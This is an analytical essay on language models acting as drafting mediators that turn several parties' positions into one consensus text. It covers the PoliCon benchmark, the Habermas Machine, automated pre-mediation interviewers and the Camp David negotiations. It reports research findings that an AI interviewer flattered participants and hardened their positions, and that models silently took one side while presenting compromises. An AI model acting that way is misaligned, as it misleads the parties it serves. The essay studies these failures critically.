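# Language models as mediators that draft consensus texts from several parties' positions

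## What it means for a language model to draft a consensus text

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can use what several parties have written about an issue to draft a *consensus text*, a single document for all of them to accept, such as a resolution, a group statement or an agreement. A party can be a person, a group, a political party or a state, and its *position* is its written statement of what it wants or rejects. A model in this role is a *drafting mediator* and takes no position of its own. Since 2022, researchers have tried such systems on small groups of people in Britain and, more recently, on the positions of party groups in the European Parliament.

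*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) includes a randomly chosen example from questions on which a group disagreed. Three people were asked whether Britain should lower the speed limit on roads. The first was content with the higher limits but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. The second wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes, burns fuel and kills. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reduced ones near schools and parks. The model used these answers to write a statement, beginning "We believe", that current limits are appropriate, that the authorities should enforce them more strictly where there are many pedestrians, and that people need more education about how speeding affects fuel use and pollution.

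*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) limits the mediator's job to combining individual views into statements that the parties can then approve or refuse. Under this definition, someone else gathers the opinions and keeps order in the discussion.

Drafting a consensus text is different from summarising. A good summary of the three answers could report that two people were broadly happy with the present limits and one wanted them lower, but it would bring them no closer to agreement. According to Bakker and colleagues, a good summary rests on accurate information, for which people generally accept a single viewpoint, whereas a consensus rests on the opinions of the particular people who are trying to agree. An outsider can therefore check a summary against the original, but only the parties can say whether they accept a joint statement. Bakker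 and colleagues fault earlier research on condensing product and film reviews for asking third parties instead of the reviewers.

Drafting also differs from haggling over a number. *Processes for Impasse Resolution* (Wagner, 1991) retells a property sale in which the buyer rose from $150,000 to $300,000 in two steps and the seller came down from $600,000 to $475,000, then held out for a further $25,000 in the form of a donation. Those offers differed only in amount, whereas opinions about speed limits differ on several issues at once. A text has many clauses, so a drafter can take enforcement from one person and schools from another, or add a measure that nobody proposed, as the model did with driver education. Chat mediators are a separate line of work because they guide a live conversation and write no joint text. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) uses GPT-4 to reword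 angry messages and suggest what a human mediator might say next. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), a model mediates a role-played buyer-seller dispute and steps in with its own messages.

### The single negotiating text

Human mediators were doing something similar long before language models. In the *single negotiating text* procedure, as Wagner describes it, the drafter listens to each side's interests and concerns, then writes one text that tries to accommodate both and shows it to them, explicitly labeled as a draft. Each side says what is wrong with the text, and the drafter keeps revising it in response to their criticism until the drafter thinks no better version is possible. The parties don't have to accept or reject the text until then. Wagner credits the idea to the international lawyer Louis Sohn, by way of Roger Fisher and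 William Ury's 1981 book *Getting to Yes*. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher’s Single Negotiating Text* credits Fisher.

The method helps because the parties work on improving a shared text instead of defending rival ones. Wagner thinks it works best early, before the sides have committed too firmly to their own proposals, or as a way out of a stalemate, and prefers a third party as the drafter because the sides may need to see the text as impartial. But the parties can get into the details of a final text too soon, the drafter has to guess how much the text should cover, and some kind of ultimatum will probably have to end the process.

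The best-known case is the Camp David summit of September 1978, where the State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* traces the text almost hour by hour. On 6 September the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, presented a proposal, and the next morning Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, disputed dozens of its points. On 8 September the American president, Jimmy Carter, told both leaders that the United States would write its own draft. The Israelis received it on the afternoon of 10 September and argued over it with the Americans from half past nine that evening until three in the morning, which led to some redrafting. Carter took the revised version to Sadat a few hours later. That afternoon Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, told the Israelis which of their suggestions the Americans had accepted or rejected.

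The text the Egyptians received already incorporated Israeli changes. They objected that it retreated from earlier American positions and made no clear reference to withdrawal from Sinai, and they handed over written comments on 12 September. The next day Carter met with one drafter from each side, Aharon Barak for Israel and Osama el-Baz for Egypt, and they spent most of the day and part of the evening rewriting the framework. The leaders signed two framework documents on 17 September, after what Wagner counts as twenty-three drafts in thirteen days.

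The actual negotiations were messier than the procedure. The two sides did not see the same first draft, and by the end they were helping to write the text as well as criticising it. Carter also had ways to influence the parties besides the wording. On 15 September he persuaded Sadat not to go home, and that afternoon American officials repeated to the Israelis their commitment to Israel's security and their readiness to supply equipment. A language model that has only the written positions can't do any of this, so any agreement it gets has to come from the text it drafts.

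A model that returns only a finished text also leaves no record of how the text was drafted. Vance, by contrast, kept a master copy showing which Israeli changes the Americans took, and according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, the ambassador to Israel, Samuel Lewis, preserved the successive drafts, many with handwritten annotations. A historian can therefore often work out where a phrase came from.

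### From citizens' opinions to party positions

The modern line of research starts with Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind. They put people in Britain into groups of four or five, collected their typed opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways, and trained a language model to write statements that the group would approve of. Its successor, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and adds a *critique round*, in which the participants object to a statement and the model rewrites it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with 5,734 participants, who preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

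In both projects the parties were private citizens who spoke only for themselves, and they were there to read the result. By contrast, *EuroCon* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, in which language models write resolutions from the positions of two, four or six European Parliament party groups. It uses 2,225 records of parliamentary deliberations from 2009 to 2022, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the name *PoliCon*. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the task from game-theoretic bargaining because real politics involves conflicts of value and unequal power. A party group controls a share of the votes, and a large one may be able to pass a text over everyone else's objections. A party group of 2011 also cannot vote on a resolution that a model wrote in 2025, so the benchmark needs a substitute for the vote.

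### Prompts, judges and goals

A *prompt* is the text that a user or a program gives to a model. Here it contains the issue, the parties' positions and instructions about what to write. It steers one response and leaves the model unchanged. Prompt length was a constraint in 2022, and Bakker and colleagues kept their groups small partly because their model could handle only a handful of opinions at once. Later models accept far longer prompts.

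*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by continuing its training on selected examples, so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. Bakker and colleagues selected statements that participants had rated, on average, at least six out of seven for quality. They also trained a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much a person with a given opinion would agree with a given draft. PoliCon, by contrast, tests general-purpose models with a prompt and no special training.

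A *judge model* is a language model that scores a text. In PoliCon it receives the background to the issue, one party's position and the finished resolution, and it estimates what proportion of that party's members would vote in favour. This estimate is a *simulated vote*. To get from there to a result for the whole parliament one needs each party's *seat share*, the fraction of all votes that it holds. If party *i* has seat share *w*ᵢ and support *u*ᵢ, total support is

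*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a resolution on falling dairy prices. The Greens have 50% of the seats, the centre-right European People's Party and the left-wing group 20% each, and a Eurosceptic group 10%. The benchmark deliberately assigns these shares at random instead of using real ones. The judge model estimates support at 50% among the Greens, 90% in the People's Party, 70% on the left and 30% among the Eurosceptics. The total is 25 + 18 + 14 + 3 = 60%, enough for a simple majority but not for two thirds. If the Greens and the People's Party swap seat shares, the same resolution with the same support inside each party reaches 72% and passes the two-thirds threshold.

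Passing a vote is one possible aim. The *utilitarian goal* is to maximise the parties' total support, *u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ. The *Rawlsian goal* is to maximise the support of the least satisfied party, min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ). It is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. In PoliCon neither goal takes account of seats. The dairy resolution scores 50 + 90 + 70 + 30 = 240 on the utilitarian goal and 30 on the Rawlsian one. If a rival draft got 55% from every party, its total would be 220 and its minimum 55, so a utilitarian would keep the original and a Rawlsian would switch. Bakker and colleagues use the average instead of the sum, which ranks drafts the same way for a fixed group.

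### Endorsement and faithfulness

All of these goals work with the same raw material, namely how willing each party is to accept the text. Call that *endorsement*. *Faithfulness* is how far the text carries what a party actually holds, without omitting it, weakening it or inventing something in its place. An invented case shows how far apart the two can be:

Suppose one party wants to ban night flights and the other rejects any new limit on flights. A language model might draft this consensus text: "We want an airport that serves the economy and respects its neighbours."

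Both parties can vote for that sentence, although it states neither one's position. It is an excellent draft by every measure in the previous section. A draft can also fail in the opposite way, by describing both positions accurately but proposing nothing the parties could adopt, as in "One of us wants a ban and the other rejects it."

Diplomats have long used wording that parties can accept without agreeing on what it means, a practice they call constructive ambiguity. In 1967 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 242, which called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" but did not specify whether that meant all of them. Egypt and Israel both accepted the resolution because its wording postponed that dispute. Eleven years later at Camp David, on the day the Israelis received the first American draft, Carter and Begin had what the State Department record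 describes as a "heated discussion" about the resolution's language.

The speed-limit statement is a milder case, and probably closer to what a language model usually does. The second participant wanted to lower the limits. The consensus text opens with the opposing view and omits this proposal, but keeps the reasons for it as material for a public education campaign. It also omits the first participant's wish to reduce some of the lower limits. If either participant rated the statement highly, that would indicate a willingness to go along with it even though it left out their proposal.

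Any compromise between conflicting positions has to drop something, so a party's endorsement seems to be enough if it reads the text, sees what it has lost and votes yes anyway. This argument is much less convincing where a judge model supplies the vote, because then no party has knowingly given anything up. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone could present a consensus statement as unanimous when it misrepresents the minority, or use it to justify a course of action that nothing else warrants.

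Ratings alone can't show how faithful a text is, since people may like a statement for other reasons. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why participants preferred their model's statements, which also received more top ratings for quality and may simply have been better written. For some statements, they left one or two members' opinions out of the prompt without telling anyone, and those members agreed with the result less than the others did. This showed that the opinions in the prompt were shaping the text, and that the model wasn't just writing agreeable prose that would have suited any group. But a text can be shaped by a participant's opinion and still leave out its main point, as happened to the person who wanted lower speed limits.

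## How each party's position is collected and condensed

A mediating model gets the parties' positions only from its prompt. If a party would rather have no resolution than accept a particular clause, but the written version of its position omits this, the model can avoid the clause only by luck. Omissions made before drafting can therefore make a consensus text less faithful to the parties' positions, and better drafting won't recover the missing information.

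Researchers can extract positions from existing records, such as parliamentary debates or election manifestos, or they can ask the parties. Extraction can cover thousands of old disputes with little effort, but the parties never see how a model interpreted their words. Asking lets the parties choose what to say and what to withhold.

### From 30,698 records to five viewpoints

Zhang and colleagues built *PoliCon* by matching roll-call votes from two public databases with the resolutions and debates on the European Parliament's website, which gave them 30,698 raw records. An issue there typically goes through more than ten rounds of revision and voting, so they kept only the final vote on each text, which removed 26,096 records. Of the remaining 4,602, they dropped 1,867 that had no debate transcript to extract positions from, leaving 2,735. After processing the text, they discarded 99 records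 with an empty resolution, 375 in which no party had a usable position, and 36 on two topics with too few cases, leaving 2,225.

Removing the intermediate votes does little harm. The missing transcripts matter more, because about 41% of the final votes lack one. If Parliament didn't debate many of those texts, the benchmark leans towards issues that someone wanted to debate.

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then condensed the material on each issue into a neutral background of at most 50 words. Its input was the title, the resolution and the whole debate, but the prompt told it not to mention debate positions, the resolution's content or political motives. The background therefore contains only a sentence or two on the events that led up to the debate and a statement of the general topic. A drafting mediator has to get almost all other information about the dispute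 from the parties' positions.

DeepSeek-R1 received the topic, the resolution, the debate and a number from 0 to 9, and returned up to five viewpoints for each party. Zhang and colleagues dropped a party from an issue if it had made no arguments in the debate. A party that voted without arguing therefore has no position in the benchmark, even though its vote shows that it had one.

### How the vote shapes the position

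The number is the share of the party's members who voted for the original resolution, expressed in tenths, rounded down and capped at 9. The model has to choose verbs that match it. At 9 the party "fully endorses" the text, with no suggestions or criticism. At 7 or 8 it "strongly supports" the text and may make one minor suggestion. At 5 or 6 it "supports with suggestions", at 3 or 4 it "conditionally accepts", and at 2 or below it "rejects". For scores of 7 or more, the prompt requires the model to recast all criticism as "enhancement opportunities", using a formula that changes "opposes X" to "proposes strengthening X".

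A party might vote for a trade agreement with 85% of its members in favour, even though its speakers spend most of the debate attacking a clause that lets companies sue governments in private tribunals. They would accept the clause as it stands but vote against any text that extended it. The score is 8, so the objection can appear only as a minor suggestion. Under a literal reading of the formula, the party proposes strengthening the tribunals, which is the opposite of what its speakers said. A model might more sensibly write that the party proposes better safeguards, but that still turns an objection into a mild preference. The prompt also requires at least three supporting points for every suggestion. If 90% of the members had voted yes, even the suggestion would have to be left out.

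The altered position would then describe this party to the drafting mediator as an enthusiastic supporter with one suggested improvement. The obvious strategy would be to make concessions to everyone else, perhaps by extending the clause that this party can't accept. The judge model scores the draft against the same altered position, so the simulated vote would be distorted too.

Showing the model the vote helps it tell a party's line from a dissenter's when members of the same party contradict one another in a debate. But the share of members who voted yes measures how united the party was, not how much it liked the text. A party that votes as a block for something it barely tolerates gets a 9, which the prompt describes as "perfect alignment". A party split between enthusiasts and bitter opponents gets a 5, or "general support". Since only votes in favour count, a party whose members all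 abstain gets a 0, and the model has to write that the party rejects the text.

Zhang and colleagues then used a program to randomly replace words of support and opposition with listed alternatives, so that the phrases DeepSeek-R1 used most often would not dominate the data. This again blurs how strongly a party supports or opposes something, because the list treats "accept" and "endorse" as interchangeable, and also "doubt" and "condemn".

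The published sample extractions come from a debate on farm payments. Kristiina Ojuland, of the liberal group ALDE, supported cutting payments by 0.7% for farmers who receive more than €5,000, opposed a cut of nearly 5%, and had no objection to a reserve for market crises if the money came from other funds. The extracted position keeps both percentages and the threshold but omits the reserve, the part a mediator could have used to build a deal. James Nicholson, of the Conservatives and Reformists, objected that the threshold would make 20% of farmers cover a deficit for which all farmers shared responsibility. In the extracted position, he rejects the threshold as "firmly doubting with their principle of equal burden-sharing". This keeps the gist of his objection, but the program probably replaced "conflicting" with "doubting".

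Ten people checked 100 samples and scored the results from 0 to 5. They gave 3 or more to over 95.8% of the condensed resolutions but to only a little over 75% of the positions, so nearly a quarter of the positions may have scored in the bottom half of the scale. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable, which I think is generous because everything later in the benchmark depends on those positions.

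Gentler rules for condensing positions would not prevent every loss of content. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech. They assessed each speaker separately because ordinary similarity scores change little when a summary omits someone. In an invented debate about buying doughnuts, a summary that ignored one of the three speakers scored 0.71 on one common measure, while a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.62.

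Every model except GPT-5 favoured speakers near the beginning and end of a debate over those in the middle, and two small models omitted many of the middle speakers entirely. Speakers of less widely used languages fared worse than English speakers, even when the models worked from official translations. The Claude models covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties, mainly because they left out less of what those parties had said.

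Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the bias from speaking order. Having them work in steps reduced this bias in all five models, though the language gap remained. The models first broke each speech down into issue, position, argument and proposal, then summarised each category across the debate, and only then wrote the final text. PoliCon's task is easier in one respect, since the model looks for one party at a time, but it still has to find that party's speeches in a long transcript.

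### Asking the parties

In the Habermas Machine experiments, each participant privately wrote a short paragraph stating their position and their reasons. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may be more candid this way because they don't meet the other participants and their views can stay anonymous. The mediator receives the original paragraphs rather than summaries of them.

The weakness of collecting positions in writing is that people who struggle to put their views into words, or who don't normally write in standard English, give the model less to work with, so it may misjudge what they would accept. Tessler and colleagues propose that a system could ask clarifying questions when it is uncertain, or coach people individually before the group stage, though they warn that a coach who builds rapport can also manipulate. Very large groups would still require condensing. For 1,000 residents,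 they imagine 100 tables of ten people. A model would merge the tables' statements in groups of ten and then merge the results, so only the first round of drafting would use participants' own words.

An interview can draw out information that a party leaves out of a written paragraph. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built an automated interviewer for pre-mediation, the private preparation that each side does with a mediator before the parties meet. They cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped substantive conversations of this kind in civil cases and 61% skipped them in family cases.

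Their system has four modules, all running on GPT-4o. The first talks to the participant in eight phases, which include exploring preferences, ranking them, looking for trade-offs and considering the other side's view. The second estimates, on scales from 1 to 5, how much the participant cares about each issue, as well as factors such as frustration and trust. The third, a critic, reviews every reply before the participant sees it. Afterwards, the last module writes a one-page report for a human mediator that ranks the party's preferences and separates its non-negotiable points from its flexible ones. PoliCon's rules remove this distinction for parties that voted yes.

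In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator, for eight to ten minutes. Afterwards, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident of a good outcome. The AI estimated participants' preferences more accurately, with a root-mean-square error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

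The AI was also too agreeable. Affirming content appeared in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% of the human mediators'. After the conversation, the AI group rated the issues 0.20 points more important on average than before, while the other group rated them 0.36 points less important. The samples are small, but the difference suggests a risk that an interviewer can harden the position it is supposed to record.

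The critic had rejected only 2.6% of messages, since each affirmation looked harmless on its own. For a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus instructed the interviewer to challenge vague answers and test unrealistic hopes, and they made the critic stricter. Affirmation fell to 16.8%. They report no importance ratings for this group, so it isn't clear whether the hardening stopped too. They also didn't follow anyone into an actual mediation or test the one-page reports there. They warn that such a report may misrepresent a party's interests.

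### What parties are willing to reveal

Even a good interviewer depends on the parties being candid. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, explain that candour is scarce because both sides gain when one reveals what it needs, but only the side that reveals it risks being exploited. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch will hide the deadline, because the seller could hold out for more money. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline.

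Yang and Nyarko had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In the treatment group, after each pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and used both interviews to draft a revised agreement. The revision took effect only if both sides accepted it, which happened in 87% of cases. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the pairs' own agreements almost never contained.

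The control pairs kept their first deal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of confidential interviews from that of having a model look for improvements. Participants could also copy private information from their role instructions, and real parties have no such instructions. A procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020), which Yang and Nyarko cite, gives more direct evidence on timing. In it, 42% of bidders recommended the project location that the buyer valued most before an auction, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterward.

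A party that writes down its position before the drafting begins has a reason to overstate its demands and to keep quiet about what it would settle for. This incentive is probably stronger in parliamentary speeches, because they are public.

### Priorities, red lines, reasons and intensity

The most direct way to measure how much a party cares about each issue is to ask for numbers. Hale and Gratch had each seller in a dispute with a buyer divide 100 points among four issues. Sellers gave an average of 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to getting the buyer's bad review removed, 15.7 to keeping up their own review of the buyer, and 15.1 to an apology. If a seller cares most about getting the bad review removed and the buyer cares most about the refund, a mediator who sees the points can propose exchanging one for the other.

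But the preferences that participants report can change. When participants restated theirs after the dispute, the rank correlation with their earlier answers was only 0.58. Yang and Nyarko describe the same problem with older negotiation software, which calculated better deals from preferences that users had entered at the start. Some users wanted something else by the time the suggestions arrived.

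Points also don't show which terms a party would refuse outright. A seller who puts 39 points on avoiding a refund might accept a partial one or might walk away.

| Method | Priorities | Red lines | Reasons | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction in *PoliCon* | Up to five viewpoints, unranked | Suppressed if most members voted yes | Some, if speakers gave them | Vote share used as a substitute |
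| Written opinion in the Habermas Machine | If the writer mentions them | If the writer mentions them | Yes | Only through wording |
| Interview by Bergen and Kraus | Ranked | Listed separately | Explored in conversation | Estimated from 1 to 5 |
| 100 points in Hale and Gratch | Ranked | No | No | Relative weights |

An interview followed by a division of points would cover all four columns but take more of each party's time. With any method, a party could also read and correct the condensed version of its position before drafting begins. PoliCon's parties can't do that, and Bergen and Kraus's report goes to the mediator. Tessler and colleagues propose a similar check, in which participants would see the reward model's predictions about them and correct any mistakes.

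## The drafting prompt and the limits it sets

After condensing the positions, Zhang and colleagues insert them into a prompt and ask a model for one resolution. The model gets no second attempt and no objections from the parties, so the resolution depends heavily on the prompt's wording. A general message before the prompt describes the model as a helpful, patient and concise assistant that gives practical advice. Neither the message nor the prompt includes an instruction to be impartial.

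### What the PoliCon prompt contains

The task prompt starts with the short neutral background. It then gives the number of parties and the topic, and states that the parties were "required to find consensus". The model therefore has to write a resolution even when a human mediator might conclude that the sides have nothing to agree on yet.

The prompt then lists the positions, each preceded by the party's name. Models are trained on a lot of text about the real party groups, so a name may lead a model to fill gaps in a position with what that party usually wants. Zhang and colleagues use random seat shares partly to keep models from relying on information about the real parliament, but they leave the real party names in. Labels such as "Party A" would make it harder for a model to add views that nobody expressed in the debate.

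After the positions, the prompt template has a slot for the goal, such as a two-thirds majority. The rest consists of rules about the text and a sample resolution to imitate. The sample is only a placeholder in the template, so the template doesn't show which issue it comes from. A resolution on another issue would mostly show the model what length and tone to use, while the real resolution on the same issue would give it much of the answer.

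The model must write one continuous paragraph that begins "The European Parliament raised". The paragraph must be "concise yet comprehensive" and focus on substance, decisions and numbers, leaving out procedural matters such as votes and amendments. Most of this wording comes from the prompt that DeepSeek-R1 was given to condense the real resolutions. That is why the model is told to focus only on "the original resolution text", even though no such text exists when it is writing a new resolution. The shared format makes drafts look like the condensed resolutions, which presumably helps the judge model treat them alike. The judge's instructions also reserve the lowest scores for texts that don't start with "The European Parliament".

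Real resolutions look different. The European Parliament's *Crisis in the dairy farming sector* (2009) has six lettered paragraphs on the state of the market, followed by thirty numbered ones. Numbering lets members amend or vote on one paragraph at a time. With a continuous paragraph, they have to accept or refuse the whole text. The resolution's verbs also vary, from "notes" to "regrets" to "insists", which shows how strongly Parliament feels about each point. The verb "raised" doesn't show how strongly a position is held, and it is an odd way to express a decision.

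The demand for decisions and numbers protects against empty drafts, like the earlier one about an airport that "respects its neighbours". *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for teaching people to find consensus, warns in its scoring rubric that a statement like "the wage should be fair" may win high support and still be of low quality. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) uses a looser prompt, which requires a statement that engages with the topic, could be acceptable to people with diverse viewpoints and avoids polarising language, but doesn't require a decision. However, the demand for numbers may also lead a model to supply figures that no party gave.

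The only rule in bold type forbids the model to name any party. Real resolutions follow the same convention, and none of the thirty paragraphs in the dairy resolution mentions a party group. Readers can still find out who wanted what, because the groups first table their own motions. The European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution* (2009) lists the groups and members behind the dairy text and the separate motions it replaced. According to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the crisis in the dairy farming sector*, five groups, not including the Greens, tabled the text. Readers can look for the Greens' reasons in their own motion.

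A PoliCon draft comes without any of these documents. It may contain concessions, but a reader can't see who made them or what they got in return. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adopts an argument from critics of the Habermas Machine that endorsement is not enough, because participants must also be able to trace and contest how a text represents them. The ban on names still allows this, since a model could leave names out of the resolution and add a separate record of *clause lineage*, which links each clause to the party position it came from, if any.

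When a party objects to something, the model has to provide "detailed solutions and mitigations". To moderate support for something, it has to add qualifications and limitations. Suppose one party wants to ban a pesticide and another wants to keep it. Under the first rule, the model might propose buffer zones around schools, and under the second, a licence that expires in three years. This may be a good compromise if the objection is about side effects. But if a party rejects the pesticide on principle, the draft still allows it with some conditions, because a mitigation assumes that the measure is going ahead.

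The prompt in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) tells the model to include even minor points that all users share and to omit details on anything they fundamentally disagree about. This keeps out clauses that some users would reject, but it leaves the disputed questions open, and a parliament often has to answer them.

The rule about qualifications also conflicts with the judge's instructions in PoliCon, under which a text can score 7 to 9 only if it carries out a supportive position "without any dilution or compromise". A model that follows the drafting prompt and moderates a party's demand therefore risks a lower score for that party.

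The prompt tells the model that it doesn't need to analyse the positions and should just write the resolution. This keeps commentary out of the text. It may also discourage a model from working out where the parties conflict before it decides between them, although two of the six models Zhang and colleagues tested reason before answering anyway.

In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle a conflict when nobody asks about it. They gave five small and mid-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal standing, such as buyer and seller, and no rule for choosing between them. The models raised the conflict in 96% of answers when asked whether the two roles were compatible, but half of their answers to ordinary tasks never mentioned it. In 45% of answers the models took one side, and 35% of the answers classed as compromises still leaned towards one. Between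 buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer.

The models in that experiment had to adopt the roles themselves rather than reconcile other people's positions, so the percentages don't carry over to resolutions. The risk still applies, because a resolution can look like a compromise and still favor one side. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that one could prompt the Habermas Machine to highlight areas of disagreement instead of writing a consensus statement. A drafting mediator could do that first and then write the resolution, so the parties would at least know which disagreements it had to settle.

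### Five goals for the same positions

The goal slot holds one of five instructions. For the three voting rules, the prompt also lists the parties' seat shares *w*ᵢ. Support *u*ᵢ is a whole number from 0 to 9 here, and each point represents roughly a tenth of a party's members.

| Goal | What the model has to aim for | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Support from more than half of the members | Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ ≥ 5 |
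| Two-thirds majority | Support from more than two thirds | Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ ≥ 6.67 |
| Veto power | The veto party's position as far as possible, plus a simple majority | Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ ≥ 5, and at least 6 from the veto party |
| Utilitarian | The largest sum of all parties' preferences | Σ *u*ᵢ |
| Rawlsian | The most benefit for parties with "the weakest positions" | min *u*ᵢ |

Of the four parties in the dairy example, the Greens hold half the seats and the Eurosceptic group, Europe of Freedom and Democracy (EFD), holds only a tenth. Under a simple majority, a draft could score 9 with the Greens and 1 with everyone else and still pass, since 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. That draft would fail under a two-thirds majority, where the other three parties' scores must average at least 4.3, weighted by seats, even if the Greens give a 9. The model therefore has to offer those parties something. It can't ignore the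 Greens either, because they would still have to give at least 5 if the other three all gave 9.

A veto can make a small party more important than a large one. Zhang and colleagues borrow the veto from the UN Security Council and give it to a party chosen at random. If they had chosen the EFD, a good draft would have started from the EFD's objections. The draft they print would then have failed, because too few EFD members support it.

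Under the utilitarian goal, an extra point of support from the EFD counts as much as one from the Greens, so the model should look for the concessions that raise total support most, even if a party that is hard to please stays dissatisfied. Under the Rawlsian goal, it has to keep trying to raise support from whichever party likes the text least.

The Rawlsian instruction isn't very clear, because a party with a "weak position" could be one that has few seats, has poor arguments or gets little from the draft. Only the last meaning matches the score. The prompt in *Generative Social Choice* is more precise, because it defines success by how satisfied the least satisfied user is.

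Under all three voting rules, the prompt also tells the model to reflect each party's position in proportion to its seats. No part of the score measures this, and the instruction's meaning isn't obvious. A party with 20% of the seats might get a fifth of the clauses or win a fifth of the disputes. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to subsidise exports at all, there may be no way to reflect its position proportionally.

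Proportionality protects small parties that the model could otherwise ignore under a simple majority, but it can also make the resolution harder to pass when a two-thirds majority is required. The largest party may already support the text, and winning the remaining votes may require giving small parties more than their share. The proportionality instruction also complicates any later finding that models favour the largest party, because the models are instructed to do so.

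### The dairy resolution, clause by clause

Zhang and colleagues print the positions and the draft for this example, both abridged. The positions amount to this:

- **People's Party:** supports a €600 million fund and mandatory origin labels, and wants to boost the use of butterfat and extend the storage of butter and skimmed milk powder.
- **EFD:** opposes longer storage, and wants action on profiteering and stricter checks on origin labels.
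- **Greens:** oppose export refunds, which are subsidies for selling the surplus abroad. They want a 5% cut in milk quotas, the limits on how much farmers may produce, and raise farmers' mental health.
- **The Left:** supports the fund, and wants investigations into price transparency and quotas until 2015.

The accompanying text adds that the Greens and the Left disagree about export refunds, although the Left's view of them is missing from its printed position. Set against these positions, the draft looks like this:

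| Clause in the draft | Printed position it matches | Added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| A €600 million EU dairy fund | People's Party; the Left, without the amount | Nothing of substance |
| No export refunds | Greens | Nothing |
| A temporary extension of butter and milk powder storage "to reduce production" | People's Party | "Temporary" and the stated purpose |
| A study on binding minimum milk prices | None | The whole clause |
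| More butterfat in food processing | People's Party | The reference to food processing |
| Stricter origin labelling, with no new taxes | People's Party and EFD | The promise about taxes |
| EU-wide mental health programmes for farmers | Greens | The EU-wide requirement |
| Milk quotas extended to 2025 | The Left, but until 2015 | Ten years |

The storage clause follows the prompt's rules closely. "Temporary" qualifies what the People's Party wants, and "to reduce production" reads like a mitigation, though not a convincing one, since storing surplus butter doesn't make farmers produce less and may even encourage them to continue. The clause includes the extension the EFD opposed and justifies it with a goal that seems to come from the Greens, who wanted to lower production by other means.

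The draft gives the Greens everything they wanted on export refunds but omits their 5% quota cut, the only figure in their printed position. The Greens are the largest party, and the model had instructions to reflect positions in proportion to seats. The draft's extension of quotas may partly make up for the omission, because quotas have to remain in force to be cut later.

Two other demands are missing, which looks like a plain mistake. The EFD wanted action on profiteering, and the Left wanted investigations into price transparency. These parties are far apart politically, but both seem to want to know who is making money between the farm and the shop, and no party objects to this in its printed position. A clause on this might have won some support from both without losing much elsewhere. The European Parliament included one in its 2009 dairy resolution, which called for more transparent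 prices and an investigation of abuses of market power.

The date is the most important detail without a visible source. EU milk quotas were already due to end in 2015, so the Left's printed demand would keep the existing timetable, while the draft would extend the quotas by another decade. The date may reflect another party's wish, the model may have made it up, or it may be a misprint.

Zhang and colleagues cut parts of the positions and the draft, marking the cuts with ellipses, so some of these readings are more certain than others. Readers can check whether a clause matches a printed position. But a demand that seems to be missing from the draft may be in one of the cut parts, and the study on minimum prices may respond to a sentence cut from someone's position. Readers would need the full texts to tell whether the model invented anything.

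A real motion illustrates how much an abridged position can leave out. In *Crisis in the dairy farming sector*, a motion tabled for the Greens, Bové, Häusling and colleagues also call for an end to export subsidies and a 5% reduction in production. But they want the EU to compensate farmers temporarily for producing less, and to treat small and medium-sized producers differently. A drafter who knew this could have proposed paying this compensation from the dairy fund, which two other parties already supported.

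The resolution that the European Parliament adopted in 2009 has enough in common with the example to be its likely source, though Zhang and colleagues don't identify it. Both texts include the €600 million fund and the longer storage period, but the resolution ends that period on 28 February 2010, while the printed draft only calls it "temporary". On export refunds, Parliament took the opposite position from the draft and asked for EU cheese to qualify in more countries. On quotas, it noted "a range of opinions" among the member states and asked the European Commission for a detailed analysis.

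That last clause accurately describes a disagreement, and the resolution still passed by 462 votes to 78, with 40 abstentions. PoliCon's prompt doesn't forbid such a clause, but a model that must concentrate on decisions and offer a solution to every objection is unlikely to write one.

### Feeding back how close a draft is to each side

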